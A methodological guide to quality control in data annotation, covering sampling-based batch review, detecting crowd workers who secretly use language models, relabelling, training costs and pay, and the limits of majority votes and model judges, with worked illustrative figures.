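Experts can also review a random sample of finished work. For *MultiWorldBench*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had three annotators compare pairs of Minecraft videos, most of them generated by AI models. Before the main work, each annotator did 30 practice comparisons and discussed wrong or ambiguous answers with the researchers. The researchers then inspected 20% of every batch. If more than 10% of the inspected answers were wrong, they had a different annotator relabel the whole batch.

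In a batch of 100, this means inspecting 20 items and accepting the batch if no more than two are wrong. Suppose that 15% of the labels are actually wrong. Treating the batch as very large, the formula used for exams gives these probabilities:

| Wrong labels among the 20 inspected | Probability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.039 |
| 1 | 0.137 |
| 2 | 0.229 |
| Batch passes (0, 1 or 2) | 0.40 |

A batch of 100 items with 15 errors, well over the permitted share, still passes 38% of the time. The same rule is much stricter for larger batches. Checking 20% of a 500-item batch means checking 100 items, and a batch that size with 15% errors passes only about 8% of the time.

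Repeated checks help catch poor annotators, since one whose error rate stays at 15% will pass three small batches in a row only 7% of the time. But a good annotator with a 5% error rate has a 54% chance of failing at least one of ten such checks. A project should therefore inspect more items from a failed batch before it retrains or removes anyone.

*On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation* (2024) describes two ways to choose the sample size. The first starts from the precision needed in the estimated error rate. Estimating a rate near 10% to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes about 140 items from a very large batch or 110 from a batch of 500. The second, acceptance sampling, sets a sample size and a maximum number of errors so that good batches rarely fail and bad ones rarely pass. For example, a limit of ten errors in a sample of 100 passes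 99% of large batches with a 5% error rate but only 10% of those with a 15% rate.

Xu and colleagues' inspectors checked whether each answer followed the instructions and fitted the videos, so they presumably saw the annotator's answer first. A reviewer may too readily accept an answer that looks reasonable. It is safer for reviewers to label the item before they see the annotator's label. Replacement labels for a failed batch need the same inspection.

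### Annotators who use language models

All these checks assume that the person who passed the exam is doing the work. *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023) estimated that 33–46% of crowd workers on a Mechanical Turk summarization task used a language model.

For *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran the same five-minute survey about drones on Prolific and Mechanical Turk in July and August 2025. They suspected 8% of participants on Prolific of using a language model, compared with 83.7% on Mechanical Turk. The Mechanical Turk figure is now mostly of historical interest, because Amazon planned to close the platform on 30 September 2026, according to TechRadar's *Amazon is shutting down Mechanical Turk after 21 years*.

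The researchers mainly looked for people who copied survey text and pasted in at least ten words from elsewhere, or who pasted something for every open question. They also counted anyone who admitted using a model. They had no way to confirm their suspicions, so the percentages are estimates. Their other findings are useful for choosing checks:

- Nobody on Prolific admitted using a model, even though the researchers promised that the answer would not affect pay.
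- Suspected users were no faster. Their median time was about ten minutes, against six for the others, although the difference was not statistically significant.
- Only 67% of suspected users passed a comprehension question that current models answered easily, compared with 91% of the others. They may have used a model for the open questions and clicked through the rest.
- Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk probably reduced model use, but 29% of the responses were then irrelevant or as short as "yes".

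Many researchers still rely on speed to detect language-model use. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 100 researchers who had collected free text from crowds. Of these, 44 had noticed language-model use, and 64% of those 44 named unusually fast work as a sign. Fast work may well be careless, but Xu and Malkin's result suggests that checking speed misses many people who use a model.

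Cox (2026) reports in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* that several contractors hired to improve OpenAI's models lost their jobs for using AI to do the work.

Most of this evidence concerns written answers. Labelling is harder to monitor because an annotator can show a model a screenshot and then click a button, without pasting anything. Asking for a written reason with some labels produces text that the project can examine.

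Agreement figures can make the problem look like an improvement. Suppose that three annotators label each item with one of two labels, and each is independently wrong 10% of the time. Two of them then start copying the answers of the same model, which is also wrong 10% of the time:

| Illustrative data | Three independent annotators | Two of the three copy one model |
|---|---|---|
| Average agreement between pairs | 82% | 88% |
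| Each annotator's accuracy on hidden gold items | 90% | 90% |
| Errors in the majority label | 2.8% | 10% |

With this copying, agreement rises and scores on the hidden gold items don't change, but the majority labels contain more than three times as many errors, all of them the model's own. If the project is evaluating that model, the model's measured accuracy will be 100%. An unsupervised exam can't detect the copying either.

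*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* gives evidence that agreement can't expose annotators who copy answers from a language model. Language models agreed with the human coders about as well as the coders agreed with each other, on both easy and difficult tasks. Crowd annotators, who could not copy and paste, agreed with those coders less. A crowd annotator who secretly used a model could therefore look unusually good if judged on agreement alone.

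A better check uses hidden gold items that popular models get wrong in a known way. If honest annotators make the same mistake on 10% of such items, an honest annotator has only a 0.2% chance of making it on at least five out of ten. The project has to measure the honest rate first, ideally with people it can watch, because items that mislead models often mislead people too. A suspicious score is still only a reason to call the annotator and ask about specific labels, not proof of cheating.

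Some projects openly give annotators a model's suggestions. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people checked tables of emissions data that an AI system had filled in. Those with a favourable view of AI left more of its errors uncorrected. More sceptical people were more accurate overall, although they changed more entries that were already right. In such projects, both the exam and the hidden gold items should include some wrong suggestions.

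### Labels made before anyone noticed

When a check reveals a decline, the project has to decide which of the annotator's earlier labels to keep. Discarding them all can be wasteful. The annotator whose accuracy collapsed after 120 pictures, for example, had labelled those 120 almost perfectly. But the decline probably began before the failed check, so it is risky to keep every label up to that point. Timestamps and earlier scores on hidden gold items can help show when the decline began.

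Suppose that an annotator fails a review after eight batches, each with ten hidden gold items:

| Batches (illustrative data) | Hidden gold items correct | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 38 of 40 | Keep the labels |
| 5 | 8 of 10 | Have an expert check 50 more items, then decide |
| 6–8 | 21 of 30 | Have someone else relabel all three batches |

The fifth batch is uncertain because an annotator who is right 95% of the time scores eight or fewer out of ten about 9% of the time.

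The remedy also depends on the cause of the errors. If the annotator forgot one rule, only the items that depend on it need new labels, and the annotator can return after an explanation and a short test on fresh items. A tired annotator may need only shorter sessions. Removal is the last resort, for annotators who repeat the same errors after these steps.

It is harder to tell when an annotator began secretly copying from a model, because their accuracy may never have fallen. Unless activity records show when the copying began, all of that annotator's labels are suspect, including the exam answers. Of the 44 researchers in Velutharambath and colleagues' survey who had noticed model use, 57% excluded the affected data, while 14% included some of it without special treatment. Setting the labels aside is better than deleting them, because the suspicion may turn out to be wrong.

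Whoever relabels the items should not see the old labels. The project should choose items by date or by rule, never only because the label disagrees with the model under evaluation. Relabelling only the disagreements would correct the errors that lowered the model's score but leave those that raised it. After relabelling, the project should score every model again and correct any results it has published.

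## Costs, pay and alternatives to training

Training annotators costs money before it produces any usable labels, and some of that money is spent on candidates who fail. Whether training is worth the cost depends on how many labels the project needs and what equally accurate labels would cost by another method, such as collecting more votes per item.

### What one long programme cost

Cen and colleagues give an unusually full account of these costs, although their annotators describe videos rather than judge model answers. The project recruited mainly video professionals. Applicants studied the training material and took multiple-choice exams on camera motion and cinematography. The project removed anyone who failed to reach 90% on any section within three attempts. Most professionals scored 80–90% within two or three exams, so the pass mark was demanding even for them.

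The paper gives several counts of the people who got through:

| Number of people | Who they were |
|---|---|
| Over 600 | Applicants |
| About 100 | Passed the "multi-stage screening" and formed the part-time pool |
| About 50 | Passed all the exams (elsewhere, the number who labelled visual features) |
| About 30 | Scored above 90% and formed the main pool |
| About 20 | Moved up to captions after labelling more than 300 videos well |
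| About 8 | Moved up again to review other people's captions |

The main text also says the project selected the top 3% of applicants, or about 18 people, which is close to the number who wrote captions. The paper doesn't explain how 50 people could pass exams with a 90% threshold when only 30 scored above 90%.

It also gives two figures for the length of the paid training. The main text mentions a month, while the appendix says that a new annotator typically needs 1.5 to 3 months to reach 90% on held-out exams. The longer figure is safer for budgeting because it covers the time needed to reach that score. Both are far longer than the 20-hour CameraBench programme.

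Pay for captions depends on accuracy. A set has ten videos with five captions each, and the annotator's worst result in the set decides how much the annotator and the reviewer earn:

| Annotator's lowest accuracy in the set | Annotator earns | Reviewer earns |
|---|---|---|
| 90% or more | $35 | $15 |
| Between 70% and 90% | $30 | $20 |
| 70% or less | $25 | $25 |
| 50% or less | $20 | $30 |
| 30% or less | $15 | $35 |

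Each row adds up to $50, so the project always pays the same amount, and mistakes only move money from the annotator to the reviewer. This pays reviewers for the extra work of fixing bad captions but also gives them a reason to find fault, so annotators can appeal and managers check reviewers at random. A reviewer whose work has major problems must redo the batch, and three such incidents lead to suspension.

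A video takes 15 minutes on average, so a set takes two and a half hours. The annotator earns $14 an hour in the top row and $6 an hour in the bottom row. The $6 rate is below the US federal minimum wage of $7.25.

The second check seems to have been worth paying for. Cen and colleagues trained a model on the annotators' corrections and tested whether it could pick the better of two captions. It did so 73.1% of the time when trained on unreviewed corrections and 89.8% when trained on reviewed ones.

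At $50 a set, captions for the project's roughly 4,000 videos would cost about $20,000. The paper doesn't report the total cost of training. If 30 people trained for 20 hours a week at $12 an hour, and none of their practice labels were usable, training would have cost between $47,000 and $94,000. That fits the researchers' statement that training was their largest single cost and the main reason they stopped at 4,000 videos.

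### The cost of a usable label

A project can estimate what it will pay for each label with a simple formula:

cost per usable label = (recruitment + training + exams, for all candidates) / (usable labels from accepted annotators) + running cost per usable label.

The upfront cost per usable label falls as the project grows, while the running cost per label, which covers wages and checks, stays about the same. If the project collects several votes per item, it should count the final label as one usable label and include the cost of all the votes in the running cost.

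Suppose 100 candidates apply to check claims against sources, and 25 pass. Each candidate costs $2 to recruit and earns $12 for an hour of training and $6 for a half-hour exam, which comes to $2,000 for all 100. An expert spends 30 hours at $50 an hour on gold labels and live sessions, which adds $1,500. A label takes one minute, so it costs $0.20 in wages. Assume also that untrained annotators are right 80% of the time, the 25 who pass 90% and the expert 95%, and that their errors are independent.

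| Who labels each item (illustrative data) | Accuracy | Cost per item, 2,000 items | Cost per item, 100,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| One untrained annotator | 80% | $0.20 | $0.20 |
| Three untrained annotators | 89.6% | $0.60 | $0.60 |
| Five untrained annotators | 94.2% | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| One trained annotator | 90% | $1.95 | $0.24 |
| Three trained annotators | 97.2% | $2.35 | $0.64 |
| The expert | 95% | $0.83 | $0.83 |

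In the small project, training is a poor investment because the expert could label all 2,000 items in 33 hours, for less than half the cost of one trained annotator per item and with fewer mistakes. In the large project, the expert would need about 1,700 hours, and one trained annotator per item is cheaper and slightly more accurate than three untrained ones. The trained and untrained options cost the same at 8,750 items.

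The result depends heavily on how long annotators stay. If the 25 accepted annotators each leave after 200 labels, the project gets 5,000 labels, and the initial $3,500 adds $0.70 to the cost of each label. This is a realistic worry, since only 8 of the 26 people who passed the exam in *A Needle in a Haystack* went on to do the final task.

### More votes instead of training

The figures for untrained annotators in the table come from counting the ways in which a majority can be right. With three annotators who are each right 80% of the time, either all three are right or exactly two are:

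0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896.

The same calculation gives 94.2% for five annotators. These results assume that annotators make errors independently, which isn't true when they misread the same rule. Suppose every annotator misreads a rule that decides 10% of the items. Each gets all of those items wrong and 88.9% of the others right, so each still has an accuracy of 80%.

| Votes per item (illustrative data) | Independent errors | Everyone misreads one rule | After an instructor explains the rule |
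|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 88.9% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 86.9% | 96.6% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 89.0% | 98.8% |
| A very large number | 100% | 90% | 100% |

Buying more votes can't raise accuracy above 90% until someone explains the rule. Extra votes can even lower accuracy on the affected items when only some annotators misread the rule. If 60% misread it and the rest make no mistakes, one annotator gets 40% of those items right, a majority of three gets 35% and a majority of five gets 32%. *Odds Law* (2026) proves the general result that, as the number of voters grows, the majority's error rate approaches the probability that some shared cause makes each voter more likely to be wrong than right.

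Hartmann (2026) reports a misreading of this kind in *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*. The experiment asked people whether "they" in a Reddit comment meant a group, one specific person, or anyone of a certain kind (as in "any expert worth their salt"). The instructions told annotators to treat "everyone" and "no one" as plural, but many put them in the third category, perhaps because another rule said that statements about "all X" belong there. Hartmann blames the inconsistent instructions and has revised the categories.

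The 48 people recruited for their knowledge of English were individually right about 70% of the time, and their majority vote was right on 86.2% of the comments. Each comment had roughly a dozen votes or more, so the majority should have been right over 95% of the time if errors had been independent and the comments equally difficult. The confusion about "everyone" affected three comments, so it explains only a little of the shortfall. The rest presumably comes from comments that were hard for everybody.

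Voting works well when most errors are personal slips or differences in judgment. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), six crowd annotators labelled German TikTok comments for hate speech, and an expert relabelled 120 of the items without seeing their answers. The expert agreed more with individual annotators (average kappa 0.65) than the annotators did with each other (0.47). We would expect this if the annotators shared a mostly correct understanding but made different mistakes, many of which a majority vote would remove.

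A project can use its pilot batch to check whether the majority's mistakes cluster around one rule. If they do, explaining that rule will improve the labels more than buying additional votes.

### Experts, students and language models

Donhauser and colleagues compared the cost and usefulness of four sources of labels for 1,000 sentences from German restaurant reviews. In the harder of the two tasks, annotators also marked the words that named each aspect. The researchers trained the same small language model on each set of labels and tested it against labels that two experts had agreed on:

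| Source of the training labels | Cost per sentence | Model's F1, easier task | Model's F1, harder task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd, three people | £0.41 | 85.6 | 65.5 |
| Students, three people | Course credits | 85.7 | 69.3 |
| Language model (Gemma 3 27B) | At most $0.0025 | 84.9 | 66.2 |
| Expert | Several hours in total | 86.4 | 71.5 |

For the easier task, it made little difference who supplied the labels, so paying for an expert would have been wasteful. For the harder task, the expert's labels gave a clear advantage over the crowd's. But the expert was checking existing labels, and labeling from scratch would have taken much longer. The crowd had only written guidelines and a short video, with no live instruction or exam, so fuller training might have closed part of the gap.

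Expert labelling from scratch can be very expensive. Kunilovskaya and colleagues estimate that their hand-labelled sample of 72 annotation tasks cost about €6,300 in staff time, or nearly €90 per task. At least two people had to read each paper, fill in 26 categories and settle their disagreements.

Kasner and colleagues estimate that marking errors in 1,000 texts costs about $500 with crowd annotators and $3.60 with o3-mini. The models were about as accurate as the people. The human estimate is probably too low. At 129 seconds per text and £10.70 an hour, wages alone come to roughly $500, so the estimate seems to leave out the qualification round. The researchers paid all 230 candidates for that round, which would have cost about £1,100 if it took half an hour each. That is more than the roughly £640 in wages for the labels they used.

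Newer models have a clearer lead in accuracy on some tasks. In Hartmann's experiment, published in November 2026, the open model Kimi K3 was right on 94.5% of the comments. Local linguistics students averaged 80.8%, and crowd annotators who claimed expertise in English averaged 68.5%. Only one of the 73 people, a student who scored 95.7%, beat the best model. The people were given a 250-word explanation and ten examples, so this experiment again compares models with lightly trained annotators.

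Imamovic and colleagues also found that a language model labelled evaluative language consistently more accurately than linguistics students, and nearly as accurately as a senior researcher. But they considered neither the human nor the model labels reliable enough to train a classifier. Models do badly on some tasks. In *Towards Cost-Efficient Video Dataset Construction with Large Language Models* (2026), the most balanced of four models reached an F1 of only 0.435. The task was hard for people too, and the two experts agreed less with each other than one of them did with a non-expert.

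Asking several models to vote is a weak substitute for asking several people. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how 1,000 pairs of sentences were related. If *n* voters' errors have an average correlation of *r*, their votes are worth about

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent ones. The correlation was 0.391, so the nine models were worth 2.2 votes. Their majority was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model 71.8%. By the same formula, *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten other model judges were worth 3.5. On questions about Colombian law, a majority of 15 models scored 84.3% and the best single model 90.5%, according to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time.

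Kohli estimates that ten human votes in similar tasks are worth between four and six independent ones. This estimate is probably too high, because the gold label was the majority vote of 100 people, so a misreading that most of them shared counted as correct.

A language model is now often the cheapest way to label ordinary training data. Its labels are much less suitable for evaluating a similar model, because both may make the same mistakes. A model also follows inconsistent instructions without flagging the inconsistency, as the best ones did in Hartmann's experiment, whereas people's comments revealed the problem. Even a team that plans to use a model for most of its labels can learn a lot from having a few people try the guidelines first.

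### Paying for training and failed exams

Many projects save money by accepting only people with a long record on the platform, which shifts the cost of screening to the workers. Kummerfeld (2021), in *Quantifying and Avoiding Unfair Qualification Labour in Crowdsourcing*, estimated this cost on Mechanical Turk, where tasks commonly required workers to have 5,000 earlier tasks approved. In several Reddit threads, workers said that reaching this number had taken them between a month and a year, with a median of 2.25 months. At 20 hours a week, the median comes to nearly 200 hours. Workers would have earned about $500 in that time at the platform's median wage of $2.54 an hour.

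A few forum posts are weak evidence for the exact figure, but workers probably couldn't complete 5,000 small tasks quickly. Better-paid work was often closed to newcomers, so even a project that paid well could depend on workers having first done months of badly paid work on other projects.

Kummerfeld also tested whether the requirement was useful by giving two tasks to workers with different records. Workers with approval rates below 99% did consistently worse, which may be why the 95% and 97% minimums that other researchers set kept out so little bad work. The number of earlier tasks had a less clear effect, and Kummerfeld concluded that projects could lower that requirement to 2,500 without much loss of quality. Each group had only about 15 people, so if half of a group did well, that share has a margin of error of around 25 percentage points.

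Newcomers can face the same problem on any platform that lets projects filter by past work. Kummerfeld prefers instead to offer almost everyone a short paid task and then invite those who did well. Unpaid screening questions replace this problem with another, because people who fail them have worked without pay.

The same reasoning applies to training and exams, because a candidate who spends an hour on guidelines and half an hour on an exam has done work the project asked for, whatever the score. Kasner and colleagues paid candidates an average of £9.58 an hour whether or not they passed. In the invented claim-checking project, paying the 75 people who failed costs $1,350. That adds about $0.68 to each label in the small project but little more than one cent in the large one, so a large project has no good financial reason not to pay them.

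Paying candidates to take the exam could attract people who click through it for the fee. A project can limit this by splitting the exam into two paid parts and inviting only those who do reasonably well on the short first part to take the longer second one.

Paying for an exam can save money. Hartmann paid 41 crowd annotators for about an hour each, then set aside the work of 23 because of inattention or low accuracy. This raised the cost of 100 usable labels from $40.98 to $93.33, while the students' labels cost $68.75. If a paid 15-minute exam had identified in advance the 18 annotators whose work was kept, the project would have paid for about 28 hours instead of 41.

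### Who is left after selection

Strict selection can also make the pool of annotators less diverse. If two equally large groups take an exam and 60% of one group but only 30% of the other pass, two-thirds of the accepted annotators will come from the first group. That group may be more skilled, or it may use words the way the experts who wrote the gold labels do. Unpaid training probably narrows the pool further, because people who need the money can't give up hours of paid work for an exam they might fail.

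Filtering annotators with an exam may do little harm when the rule is clear and any careful person can apply it, but it matters a great deal when the labels depend on who gives them. Kunilovskaya and colleagues cite studies in which people's demographic backgrounds affected what they found offensive, and their political attitudes affected what they labelled as sexist. Kummerfeld warns that filtering may bias the sample on such tasks, and suggests weighting the answers if the sample is large enough. But weighting can't restore a group that the exam has removed entirely, and if only two members of a group remain, it treats their individual views as the view of the whole group.

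Hartmann accepted only women aged 20 to 27, reasoning that young women tend to lead changes in language and are more likely to use singular "they". That was a reasonable way to look for people who would understand the pronoun, but a project could not use the same group to measure how natural a model's replies sound to English speakers in general.

A project can look for unfair exam items by comparing different groups' scores on each one. If members of one group do much worse on an item but can use the guidelines to defend their answers, the gold label is probably wrong or the rule is unclear.
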